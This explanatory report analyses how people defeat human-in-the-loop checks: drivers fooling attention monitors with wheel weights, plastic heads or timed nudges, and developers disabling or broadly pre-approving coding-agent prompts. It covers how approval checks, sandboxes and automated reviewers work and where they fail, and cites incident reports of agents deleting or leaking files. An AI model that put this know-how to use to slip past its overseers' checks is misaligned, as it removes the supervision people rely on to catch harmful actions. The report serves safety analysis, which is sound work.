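# How and why people defeat human-in-the-loop checks on AI systems

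## What is a human-in-the-loop check, and what counts as defeating one?

A human-in-the-loop check is a point at which an AI system needs a person's attention or approval to continue. Most of the evidence about these checks comes from partial driving automation and coding agents. Partial driving automation steers a car and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise throughout. SAE International, an engineering standards body, places it at Level 2 on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and also runs commands and changes files on its user's machine. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products, including several coding agents, and found that 15 stop to get the user's approval for individual actions.

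Safety claims often rest on these checks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. If the stated use is "with an attentive driver" or "with a user who approves each command", the argument holds only to the extent that the driver is actually attentive or the user actually judges the commands. Circumvention undermines that premise. Here, circumvention means a deliberate act that lets the system continue without the human supervision the check is meant to secure.

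### The parts of a check

A human-in-the-loop check has a trigger, a warning or question it shows the person, a way to read the person's response, and a consequence if no response comes.

An attention check tries to establish that a person is supervising. One example is the hands-on warning in the 2025 Nissan Leaf, an electric car, as described in its owner's manual. When the driver's hands have been off the wheel for a period, the car displays a message and a warning light, then flashes the message and beeps, then pulses the brakes twice. Sensors in the steering wheel detect touch and torque (turning force), so the driver can clear the warning by putting a hand back on the wheel or turning it lightly. If the driver does neither, the car slows to a stop in its lane with the hazard lights on. A driver who lets the third warning come up several times also loses steering assistance until the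 ignition is turned off and on again. This is a lockout, the temporary withdrawal of automation after a driver ignores repeated warnings. Tesla's manual page for *Autosteer* describes a longer lockout, in which the feature is unavailable for a week after three drives that end in lockout.

An approval check holds an action until a person says yes. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has one in its Manual mode. It prompts the user when the agent tries to do most things that edit files, run commands or reach the network, though most commands that only read files run without a prompt. The prompt shows what the agent is about to do. In the example from Anthropic's documentation, it shows a short description ("Run the test suite") and the exact command. The action waits until the user chooses from a menu. In scripted runs, which have no prompt, the program by default denies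 any action that needs approval unless approval was arranged beforehand.

Failing to respond to a check has different consequences in a car and in a coding agent. A car at speed cannot wait for its driver, so an attention check has to escalate. Its last step, stopping in a live traffic lane, is itself hazardous, which is presumably one reason it comes last. A coding agent can wait all night, but the user loses time with each prompt left unanswered.

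### What the check reads

The checks in the Leaf and Claude Code each detect a proxy signal, something measurable used in place of real supervision. The signal is a touch or turn of the steering wheel in the Leaf and a keystroke at the menu in Claude Code.

In its 2017 report on a fatal Tesla crash at Williston, Florida, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, called wheel torque a "poor surrogate means" of judging a driver's engagement. Driving is a visual task, and a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. The crash also shows a different weakness. The driver used the automation for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time, about 1%, but mostly carried on anyway. The driver had no need to fool the check, because the car's response when it detected no hands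 was too weak and came too late.

Cameras that track the driver's eyes come closer to measuring attention, but gaze is still a proxy for it. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (NTSB, 2026) examined one such monitor, in Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system. Looking away from the road for five seconds triggered alerts that escalated to braking, but a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. In the last five seconds before a crash in San Antonio, the driver looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, and at the infotainment screen for the rest. The monitor classified him as attentive. After a crash in Philadelphia, investigators put a stand-in driver in the same model of car with a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The monitor recorded looking at the phone as looking at the windshield.

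The gap is even wider with an approval check, because a person approves a command with the same keystroke whether or not they have considered it.

A check's signal can be wrong in either direction. Gloves or a wheel cover can hide a driver's hands from the Leaf's sensors, so a driver who is supervising properly gets warned anyway. False alarms like this teach people to discount the warning. Circumvention is possible because of the opposite error, where the check receives its signal even though the person isn't supervising.

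### Five forms of circumvention

Some people defeat a check by faking the signal it relies on. In its *CONSUMER ADVISORY* (2018), the US car-safety regulator, NHTSA (the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration), announced that it had ordered a company to stop selling a device marketed for "nag reduction" in Teslas. Such devices, including steering-wheel weights, leave the monitor running but make it register hands on the wheel when there are none.

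Others do the least that satisfies the check. The signal is genuine, because the driver's own hand turns the wheel, but the driver may supervise no more than the sensor can detect. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) observed 14 drivers who were new to partial automation for a month as they used Tesla's Autopilot. Malay Mail (2024) reported that the drivers set off 3,858 attention warnings in more than 19,300 km, about one every 5 km, and responded within about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel. An attentive driver with a light grip would do the same, so the count alone is weak evidence that the drivers were inattentive. But the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that took part in the study, reported in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that many of the drivers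 learned the timing of the reminders, and that some used that skill to carry on with distracting activities.

Only approval checks can be defeated by approving actions in advance. Claude Code's prompt includes an option to say yes and not be asked again about commands of that kind. Choosing it saves an allow rule, which lets a class of actions run without a prompt, including in later sessions on the same project. Wang and colleagues object that these choices only ever expand what an agent may do without asking, since no product they surveyed has a principled way to narrow it again.

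A user can also rubber-stamp, which means answering every prompt without judging any of them. Wang and colleagues point out that one request, such as reworking a program's login code, can bring up dozens of prompts, and that users turn into "OK-button machines".

Finally, a person can disable the check so that no warning or prompt appears. Claude Code, for example, has a bypass mode in which the agent runs without asking for permission.

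Some of these forms are easier to count than others. In a log, a convincing fake and a rubber-stamped approval both look like compliance. Disabled prompts and allow rules are easy to count because they are recorded as settings, though a setting doesn't show whether the user was watching the agent's work in some other way. A circumvention rate is the share of uses, sessions or harmful actions in which people circumvented the check. Any such rate probably captures open circumvention more completely than concealed circumvention.

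### Circumvention, drift and error

People who are trying to supervise can still lose attention or make mistakes, and these failures are not circumvention. The older literature on automation has terms for some of them, but does not distinguish them from circumvention in quite the way needed here.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished the use of automation from its misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. False alarms commonly cause disuse, often because whoever set the alarm ignored how rare the danger was. If one command in a thousand is dangerous and every command triggers a prompt, 999 of every thousand prompts interrupt a harmless command. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for how people will then perform, and it can promote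 both misuse and disuse.

A check is itself automation, so circumventing it can fall under two of these headings at once. A developer who switches off an agent's prompts because nearly all of them are needless has stopped using the check, and may be relying too heavily on the agent. Sources also differ on whether misuse is intentional. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats it as inadvertent, while the NTSB separates unintentional disengagement, such as mind-wandering, from "intentional misuse", such as texting or watching videos behind the wheel.

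The psychologist James Reason distinguished errors from violations by intention, which serves better here. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of *The Human Contribution* (2008), he describes errors as deviations. They include slips and lapses, which depart from what the person currently intends, and mistakes, which depart from a suitable route to the goal. The next chapter, *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, describes violations as usually "deliberate but non-malevolent" departures from safety rules. The person intends to break the rule but not to cause the harm that sometimes follows. Ireland's Health and Safety Authority takes the same view in *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances* and adds that most people who deviate want to get the task done.

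Reason distinguishes several kinds of violation. Routine violations cut corners, as walkers do when they wear a track across a lawn instead of using the path. Optimising violations serve a private end such as excitement. Situational violations occur where the rules leave no workable way to do the job. For example, British railway shunters were forbidden to stand between wagons that were moving together, but some couplings would reach only when the buffers were compressed, so shunters stood there anyway, and some died. A driver who nudges the wheel to quiet a warning commits something that resembles a routine violation. A developer who bypasses a prompt because an overnight job cannot finish until someone answers it is closer to a situational one.

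Two of Reason's refinements also apply to human-in-the-loop checks. First, a deliberate act can rest on an error, as when somebody breaks a sound rule after misjudging the danger. Reason calls this a mistaken circumvention and gives the reactor operators at Chernobyl as the worst example. Second, some violations are correct. On the burning oil platform Piper Alpha in 1988, most of those who obeyed the instruction to muster in the accommodation area died, while divers who ignored it and climbed down were among the survivors. Classing an act as circumvention therefore leaves open whether the person was wrong to do it.

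Habit makes it harder to tell whether someone is defeating a check deliberately. Reason observes that shortcuts people first take out of necessity often turn out to be easier, and they become an automatic part of the job. A driver who has nudged the wheel many times no longer decides to do it, and neither does a developer who is used to pressing yes. Reason still counts such habits as violations, which seems right if the person once chose the shortcut and could still drop it, but is less convincing if they slipped into it without noticing. An outside observer will seldom know which happened.

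Cases where the maker provides a way to turn off the check are even harder to classify. A user who picks an option offered in the prompt breaks no rule, so in Reason's terms there may be no violation. The choice can still be circumvention as defined here, because the definition depends on the missing supervision. But circumvention requires an act by the user, and sometimes there is none. By November 2026 Anthropic had made "auto mode" the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in Claude Code's terminal and code-editor versions. In that mode a second model approves or blocks actions in the user's place. A user who leaves the default alone has circumvented nothing, because it was the company that decided to take the person out of most approvals.

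### Four cases

A driver in winter gloves has both hands on the wheel and is watching the road, but the sensors don't detect the hands and a warning appears. The driver twists the wheel slightly to clear it. This is not circumvention, because the warning was a false alarm and the driver was supervising the whole time.

The San Antonio driver is harder to classify. He glanced briefly at the road three times, and he received two alerts for looking away in the half-minute before the crash. The NTSB attributed the crash to distraction and overreliance on the automation, and nothing in its account suggests that he was timing his glances to restart the monitor's count. On that evidence, he was distracted and the check failed to catch it. A driver who had learned that a brief glance was enough, and used it to keep reading the screen, would have been doing the minimum to satisfy the check, but the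 recorded glances could be identical.

A developer reads the command in a prompt, thinks it will delete temporary files, and approves it, but the command deletes the project's data. The developer did supervise, but badly, which in Reason's terms is a mistake.

Another developer turns off the prompts while an agent works inside a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what its actions can affect. Anthropic recommends its bypass mode only for isolated environments, so this is the intended use. The next day, the developer starts the agent on a machine connected to a live customer database and leaves the prompts off to save time. This is circumvention by disabling the check, whereas it would be a lapse if the developer had forgotten that the prompts were off. The risk to the database would be the same in either case.

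## How do drivers get past checks on their attention?

Cars with partial driving automation check the driver's attention with sensors in the steering wheel, a camera in the cabin, or both. Some drivers get past these checks with an object that imitates a hand or a face. Others learn which response clears a warning and how soon they have to give it.

### What the sensors measure

A torque sensor measures turning force on the steering wheel, so it misses a hand that rests on the rim without pulling on it, and it registers a knee or a hanging weight as readily as a hand. Both errors appeared in Mueller and colleagues' study of new Autopilot users, whose cars relied on torque alone. Among reminders that went no further than the first warning and had the driver's hands visible on video, 52% began with at least one hand already on the wheel. Drivers also cleared 126 of the study's 3,858 reminders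 with a knee or another part of the body.

The sensor also affects how people hold the wheel. A driver has to pull hard enough for the sensor to detect, but pulling too hard switches Autopilot's steering off. Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, interviewed 103 Tesla drivers, and 63 of them described driving with one hand while Autopilot was on. Some found it more comfortable, and others did it because one hand was enough for the sensor and using both risked switching the steering off.

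A touch sensor detects the small change in electrical capacitance caused by a hand on the steering wheel's rim. It can detect a motionless hand, which a torque sensor can't, but it doesn't measure whether the driver is awake or ready to steer. One driver interviewed by Nordhoff and colleagues had nodded off with Autopilot on, and explained that their hands, resting on the wheel, had kept giving the car its feedback. Tesla's sensor measures torque, but a touch sensor would presumably have registered the driver's hands too.

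A cabin camera measures attention more directly, because software can estimate from the image where the driver's head and eyes are pointing. But it needs a clear view of the face, which dark glasses or poor light can prevent. Annotators who reviewed the video frame by frame for Mueller and colleagues could not code the driver's gaze in 1,229 of 3,786 episodes, about a third. Those were research cameras, and the infrared cameras in some production cars work better in the dark.

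Even a camera with a perfect view of the driver shows only where the eyes are pointed. Fifteen of the 103 interviewees described letting their minds wander or falling asleep with Autopilot on. One compared the experience to coming out of a thought with no memory of the last stretch of road, and a driver in that state may have been facing forward the whole time.

Nor does any of these sensors, by itself, establish that its signal comes from the driver.

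### Faked hands and faked faces

In June 2018, NHTSA ordered the Autopilot Buddy, a weight for the steering wheel, off the US market. Imitations stayed on sale, according to Electrek's *Tesla's self-driving safeguards fooled by $30 doll heads* (2026). Some of the drivers Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed in 2022 used weights that clip to the wheel, and others had made their own. One described nodding off for a moment after 17 or 18 hours of driving and deciding it was time to take the weight off. That driver evidently meant to restore the check when it was needed, but someone that tired is in a poor state to judge when that is.

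Consumer Reports (2021), a US product-testing organisation, showed that the torque sensor could not detect an empty driver's seat. On a closed half-mile track, its engineers got a 2020 Tesla Model Y to drive on Autopilot with a small weight on the wheel and nobody in the driver's seat. The car followed its lane up and down the track several times without giving any warning.

Autopilot failed to detect whether a driver was present at all, which should be much easier than detecting attention. The driver's seat already had a weight sensor for the seat-belt warning and airbags, but Autopilot didn't use it to confirm that somebody was sitting there. One of the engineers thought that other makers' cars might be open to the same abuse if they lacked a driver monitor. The test shows that the check could fail completely, but not how many owners had tried the same thing, since the people involved were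 trained test drivers who kept below 30 mph with a safety crew standing by.

About a month later, Consumer Reports added that the owner of a new Model Y had posted the car's software release notes online. According to the notes, the cabin camera could now detect an inattentive driver while Autopilot was on. In such a car, a weight on the steering wheel could still imitate a hand, but it would not get past the camera check.

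By June 2026, sellers in China were offering miniature plastic heads, some modelled on celebrities, that could fool a driver-monitoring camera when placed in its view. Electrek found them on Chinese shopping platforms for $20 to $50, under names such as "travel companions", with reviews from customers who wanted to look at their phones, eat or nap. Some sellers instead offer a small screen that plays a loop of a blinking face, which would matter if the camera software looked for movement.

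The main evidence that fake plastic heads fool Tesla's safety camera traces back to one driver. WIRED broke the story, according to newmobility.news' *Chinese Tesla drivers defeat safety camera with fake $30 plastic heads* (2026). Carscoops' *A $10 Ronaldo Doll Head Is Fooling Tesla* reports that a Model 3 owner told WIRED about using a figurine on a road trip and going about 30 minutes on Autopilot without a distraction warning. Electrek, citing another outlet, describes what appears to be the same half-hour and adds that the driver was eating sunflower seeds with one hand and filming with the other.

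So several articles rely on one owner's account. It is plausible, given that people are paying for the heads, but testing it would require removing the head and checking whether the warnings return with the same car and the same behaviour.

### Learning when to respond

Mueller and colleagues give the most detailed record of drivers who get past attention checks without any device. Their 14 participants, 12 of them men, each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month after half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour on the road. Cameras filmed the driver, the car's display and the road ahead. For every attention reminder, annotators coded what the driver's eyes and hands were doing from 10 seconds before it began until 10 seconds after it ended. The data cover 1,233 trips and 12,161 miles on Autopilot.

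Autopilot's warnings escalated in four stages. The first was silent and consisted of a small icon, a message to apply slight turning force to the wheel, and a flashing blue light on the display. The second added a tone, and the third a double tone. In the fourth, a continuous tone sounded, the car slowed, and Autopilot became unavailable for the rest of the drive. The car could skip stages, and three times it went straight from the first to the last.

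Of the 3,858 reminders, 3,786 (98%) ended at the silent stage. The other 72 escalated, and 16 of those ended in lockout. Most of the lockouts (12) came from one driver, and the remaining four came from three others. In eight of the nine lockouts where the video showed the driver's hands, they were on the wheel when the first warning appeared. Those drivers may have been ignoring the warnings, or may not have realised that touching the wheel wasn't enough.

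The pattern changed over the month:

| Tesla study, Mueller and colleagues | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts (number) | 9 | 1 |
| Average length of a first-stage reminder | 3.45 seconds | 3.08 seconds |
| Reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

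Drivers were clearing the first warning sooner and seldom letting it escalate. But in the seconds around those first warnings, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth. The share of time spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by 9 points, and so did the share spent looking down or over the shoulder.

When their hands were off the wheel, the drivers took about 2.8 seconds to put one back in both the first week and the fourth. By the fourth week, though, they let go again about a second sooner.

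The check's log could look better while attention got worse, because it records warnings and drivers' responses but not what drivers were doing before each warning. Suppose one driver reads a phone for a minute and ignores the reminders until they escalate. Another reads for 20 seconds, nudges the wheel when the silent reminder appears, and does this three times. Both have spent a minute reading, but the first driver's log contains an escalation, while the second's contains three reminders, all answered within seconds. A carmaker that judged the check by its escalations, lockouts and response times would conclude from this study that drivers had become more attentive. The only sign to the contrary was the rising number of first-stage reminders, and each of those looks harmless when the driver responds promptly.

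Part of the change could have a more innocent explanation. In the first week, most reminders went to people who already had a hand on the wheel, so the video around those reminders would show fairly attentive drivers. If drivers then learned to hold the wheel in a way the system detected, there would be fewer of these false alarms, and the video around the remaining reminders would show less attentive drivers on average, even if nobody's behaviour had got worse.

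The figures in the table allow a rough check on this. Reminders that began with a hand on the wheel fell from about 210 per 1,000 miles to about 140, as we would expect from the innocent explanation. But reminders that began with both hands off rose from about 50 to about 190, so drivers were letting go more often.

The evidence about where drivers looked is weaker. Glances down or over the shoulder rose by 9 points while glances at the central display fell by 8, so most of the extra time looking elsewhere seems to have come from the display and not from the road. It is unclear whether this meant less attention to driving, because the display shows both the car's speed and the music, and the annotators could not reliably tell which one a driver was reading. The silent first-stage reminder also drew drivers' eyes from the road. They looked at the road 77% of the time just before the reminder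 and 56% of the time during it, because many turned to the display.

The change's effect on safety is also unclear. Longer lapses of attention carry a greater crash risk, so many short lapses may be safer than a few long ones. IIHS acknowledges that the effect is hard to measure, but argues that lapses can become so frequent that the attention between them is of little use. The study can't settle this because it examined only the seconds around each reminder, not whole trips.

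The study also cannot show how many of the nudges were circumvention, because the activities it counts as unrelated to driving include hands-free phone calls and conversations with passengers, which people have in any car.

### Distraction with hands on the wheel

Drivers can also avoid reminders by continuously satisfying the hand sensor while they do something else. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), a companion study, shows how much distraction this allows. It followed 29 drivers in the Boston area who each had a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's partial automation, Pilot Assist, used a torque sensor and prompted drivers to steer if their hands were off the wheel for too long.

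Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before either update. Group B drove after the first update, which kept the automatic steering available on more of the road. Group C drove after the second, which made the warnings more urgent. The table gives the share of motorway driving time each group spent on visual-manual activities, such as handling a phone, using the car's controls, eating or grooming.

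| Volvo study, Reagan and colleagues | Driving manually, weeks 1–2 | Driving manually, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours on Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| Group B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| Group C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

In groups A and B, distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled between the first half of the month and the second. This resembles the Tesla result but is based on little driving, as the last column shows. Group B's 24.7% is a share of about 36 minutes in total across ten people, so one long meal at the wheel could change it considerably. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement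 after a month, but that statement is based on an earlier analysis of group A that also covered little driving.

Group C provides better evidence, with nearly 26 hours on Pilot Assist over the month. Its drivers spent about a third of that time on visual-manual activities, roughly twice the share when they drove manually, although the difference was statistically significant only in the first two weeks. They had both hands off the wheel for no more than 2% of their time on Pilot Assist, so a sensor that detects hands on the wheel would rarely have registered a problem.

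The researchers had recruited group C for heavier motorway driving, and its training dwelt more on the benefits of the automation, so it would be a mistake to blame its distraction on the more urgent warnings. In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, the published version of the study, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) call the result unexpected and suggest that a lot of driving on roads where the system works well may bring distraction on sooner. Still, the results show no sign that stronger reminders to keep hands on the wheel held drivers' attention on the road.

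Drivers' own reports are consistent with this. In *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) describe a 2021 survey of 604 people who regularly used General Motors' Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist or Tesla's Autopilot. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but watches their eyes. The other two require hands on the wheel, and Autopilot gained camera monitoring on some cars that year. The table shows the share of drivers who said they did each thing at least sometimes, with the system on and with it off.

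| Survey answers, system on / off | Super Cruise | ProPILOT Assist | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texting | 49% / 14% | 19% / 10% | 44% / 18% |
| Looking away from the road for more than a few seconds | 54% / 12% | 22% / 10% | 44% / 19% |
| Both hands off the wheel for more than a few seconds | 44% / 5% | 15% / 8% | 40% / 14% |
| Sleeping | 3% / 2% | 3% / 2% | 10% / 6% |

The Super Cruise column suggests that a camera doesn't keep every driver's eyes on the road. More than half of Super Cruise users said they at least sometimes looked away for more than a few seconds, despite a monitor meant to detect this. They may have looked back before the monitor warned them, or been willing to accept a warning.

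However, the owners differ as well as the systems. Autopilot users were younger than the others, and most Super Cruise and Autopilot users were men. The small percentages also call for some caution. In the Autopilot group, 6% said they sleep at least sometimes while driving without automation, but some respondents probably misread the question or weren't serious, and a similar amount of noise may affect the other answers.

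### How common is each trick?

Nobody appears to have published how often drivers across a whole fleet get around an attention check, whether as a share of drivers, trips or miles. The available figures are narrower.

Nordhoff and colleagues provide the nearest thing to a count of drivers who use weights. Of their 103 interviewees, 21 described driving hands-free on Autopilot for longer than the system allows. Some put weights on the wheel and some steered with their knees, so fewer than 21 used weights. The 21 also can't be turned into a circumvention rate for drivers in general, because the researchers recruited through online forums and owners' groups. The sample therefore leans towards enthusiasts, and 91% of it was male. The count may also be too low, since it includes only people who brought up the practice in a broad conversation about their driving, and others may have kept quiet.

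The same interviews suggest that the rate depends heavily on the automation. Most of these drivers also had Full Self-Driving Beta, a test version of Tesla's system for city streets, which still required constant supervision. Only two described driving hands-free with it. Several said it made too many mistakes for them to look away.

The IIHS survey used a more direct question, asking people who had received reminders whether they had done anything to stop them so that they could carry on with another activity. Mueller and colleagues report that some drivers found the safeguards annoying and tried to get around them, though most people found them helpful and felt safer with them. A yes shows that a person has done this at some time but not how often, and it could mean nudging the wheel as well as hanging a weight on it.

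Lockouts are a poor measure of how often drivers get past attention checks. A lockout means the driver failed to satisfy the check, so the drivers who are best at getting past it never appear in the figures. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports that about 40% of the Autopilot and Super Cruise users surveyed said their system had at some point switched off and would not come back on, though some of them had confused a brief suspension with a lockout. In the Tesla study, 16 of 1,233 trips (1.3%) ended in lockout.

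The only evidence on plastic heads and empty seats comes from product listings, videos and individual accounts. A listing shows that somebody expects to sell a product, but not how many people use it while driving. Electrek mentions more than 100,000 Teslas with hacked devices that switched on Full Self-Driving in countries that had not approved it. But those devices bypass a restriction on where the software may run, and the figure doesn't show whether the owners were watching the road.

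Carmakers' own records would cover far more driving than any of these studies, but they could miss drivers who successfully fool the check. If one of the 14 drivers in the Tesla study had fooled it all month with a weight on the steering wheel, that driver's log would have shown the fewest warnings in the sample.

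## How do developers switch off or pre-approve a coding agent's prompts?

Developers can usually remove an approval check through the agent's own menus and settings, whereas a driver has to fool or satisfy a sensor. Anthropic has published figures on how often Claude Code's users do this.

### From proposal to execution

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent why a program prints the wrong date, and the agent's model writes a short Python script to reproduce the fault. The model can't run anything itself, so it produces a structured request that names a tool and the text to pass to it. A surrounding program, called the harness, then carries out the request, blocks it or prompts the user.

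Harnesses can check some requests more closely than others. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a harness's built-in tools, such as its file editor, from the shell, through which an agent can run any program on the machine. A request to the file editor names the file, so the harness can apply a rule about that file. A shell command, such as one that runs a Python script, gives the harness only a line of text, which may not reveal what the command will do.

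Before running a command, Claude Code compares it with the user's standing rules. A deny rule blocks it, an ask rule forces a prompt, and an allow rule lets it run. If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the session's mode. In Manual mode, the user gets a prompt. If the user approves, Claude Code runs the command and passes the output back to the model, which makes its next request. One session can repeat this loop hundreds of times.

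Approving a command once lets it run but doesn't turn off later prompts. Choosing "Don't ask again" saves a rule that allows matching commands to run without a prompt, and products differ in how much that rule covers. Zhong and colleagues show a prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for a shell script that replaces one word in a file outside the project. The user can also choose not to be asked again about the script's editing command, but that command can rewrite other files. OpenCode, another coding agent, saves narrower rules. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, OpenCode uses a dictionary of about 130 entries to set how much of a command the rule must match, so permission to commit changes with Git, a version-control tool, doesn't extend to everything else Git can do.

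A user can also write an allow rule in a settings file before any prompt has appeared.

Changing the mode affects many kinds of action at once. One Claude Code mode lets the agent create, change and delete files in the working directory without prompting, and Anthropic intends it for people who would rather review the changes afterwards. The Python script would still trigger a prompt in that mode but would run immediately in bypass mode. Deny rules and explicit ask rules still apply in bypass mode, and a command that Claude Code recognises as deleting the user's whole home directory still triggers a prompt, although users can turn that prompt off too. Users have to enable bypass mode when starting the session and, the first time only, accept responsibility for what the agent does without permission checks.

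### Why a rule for an interpreter permits almost anything

An interpreter, such as Python's, runs whatever code it receives, so a rule that allows every command beginning with the interpreter's name puts no limit on that code. The code can delete files, read passwords, send data over the network or start other programs, including ones the user never chose to allow. Blocking dangerous commands separately doesn't help much. If a user blocks the usual command for deleting files, a Python script can delete the same files with one of Python's built-in functions, as Zhong and colleagues point out.

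A rule for a code formatter is much safer, because a formatter does one job and the user knows roughly what it will do.

Package managers, which install the other software a project needs, raise the same problem as interpreters because they can also run scripts listed in the project's files. The agent can often edit those files, so it may be able to change what an approved command does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that rules approving interpreters, package-manager scripts or the whole shell grant arbitrary code execution, and that many users set them up for convenience. Claude Code ignores these rules in auto mode because otherwise its automated reviewer would never see the commands most able to cause damage. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user leaves auto mode. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of such rules is bound to be incomplete.

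### How many users do it?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) gives the following figures. The figures on allow rules describe users' settings in June.

| What users did in Claude Code | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote an allow rule for shell commands | 49.5% | Active command-line users |
| Allowed every shell command | 5% | Active command-line users, or only those with a rule |
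| Allowed an interpreter, or something equally broad | 43% | Active command-line users, or only those with a rule |
| Had used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% | Users |
| Started in bypass mode | 25% | Interactive sessions |

Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active command-line users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active command-line users, 48% of those users had a rule that permitted nearly anything, and almost everyone who had written a rule had written one this broad. If they are shares of the users with a rule, about 24% of active command-line users had still, in effect, switched off most of the shell prompts.

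The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. Some of that growth could occur without anyone becoming less careful, because a rule stays in the settings file until the user removes it. The longer people use the product, the more of them will have written at least one.

The 62% also accumulates over time, and it counts someone who once chose "don't ask again" for a harmless command the same as someone who bypasses every prompt. The 25% is a better guide to current practice because it counts sessions, though this gives heavy users more weight. It leaves out sessions that switched to bypass mode partway through, and it doesn't show how many ran in an isolated environment.

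Anthropic published these figures to support making auto mode the default, so it had a reason to choose ones that make manual approval look weak. The figures also predate 14 August, when auto mode became the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Users who see fewer prompts have less reason to write broad rules or bypass the checks, so the shares may have changed a good deal since June.

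### Other coding agents

Anthropic's figures don't transfer directly to other products, because each product prompts the user at different points. Zhong and colleagues compared the default settings of six agents. Their entry for Claude Code describes manual approval, not auto mode.

| Agent | Edits inside the project | Files outside the project | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Prompts | Prompts | Optional |
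| Codex | Allows | Prompts for reading, blocks writing | On, but can fall back |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | On, but can fall back |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Prompts | Blocks | Optional |
| Copilot in VS Code | Prompts | Blocks | Optional |
| OpenCode | Allows | Prompts | None |

The columns on edits and files cover only built-in tools, because shell commands go through separate filters. "Can fall back" means that when a command fails inside the sandbox, the harness offers to rerun it outside. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers push users to disable the sandbox altogether.

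These defaults affect what a circumvention rate would measure. A Codex user who changes no settings gets project edits without prompts, while a Claude Code user in Manual mode has to switch modes to get them. A count of changed settings would include the Claude Code user who switched but not the Codex user, even though neither approves edits one by one.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of these, 79% used Claude Code, 59% used Copilot's agent mode and about half used Codex. When asked about seven types of action, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or external services. Because 91% of the developers used more than one agent, these answers can't be tied to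 a particular product. The sample wasn't representative, as the researchers recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared five commercial agents with 21 proposed permission systems and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control. This suggests that awkward approval checks are not unique to Claude Code.

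### Reports of damaged and leaked files

Zhong and colleagues also collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Most came from GitHub issue pages. Of the 290 reports, 158 were incidents with confirmed harm, 49 were demonstrated attacks and 83 were weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. Claude Code accounted for 97 reports, Codex 61, Cursor 37, Gemini 32 and Copilot 28. These counts depend on how many people use each agent and how readily they report problems, so they don't show which agents are safer.

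The researchers attributed causes to the model, the harness and the user's review, and often gave a report more than one cause. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt hadn't given the user enough information to judge the action. At least six reports involved both.

One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. In Reason's terms, this was close to a situational violation, because the protection blocked a legitimate task.

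Auto-approval played a part in 28% of the reports. Estimating the risk of running without prompts would also require knowing how many sessions ran that way and caused no trouble. The reports cover more than a dozen agents over two years, so comparing the 28% with the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode doesn't show that skipping prompts adds little danger.

Some of the 80 cases might have happened even with prompts on. Zhong and colleagues describe how a malicious component could read the user's login keys during a project build, when the user would see only a routine prompt to approve the build.

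### Do experienced users supervise less?

People let Claude Code run more freely as they gain experience, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that lasts until the agent finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts it.

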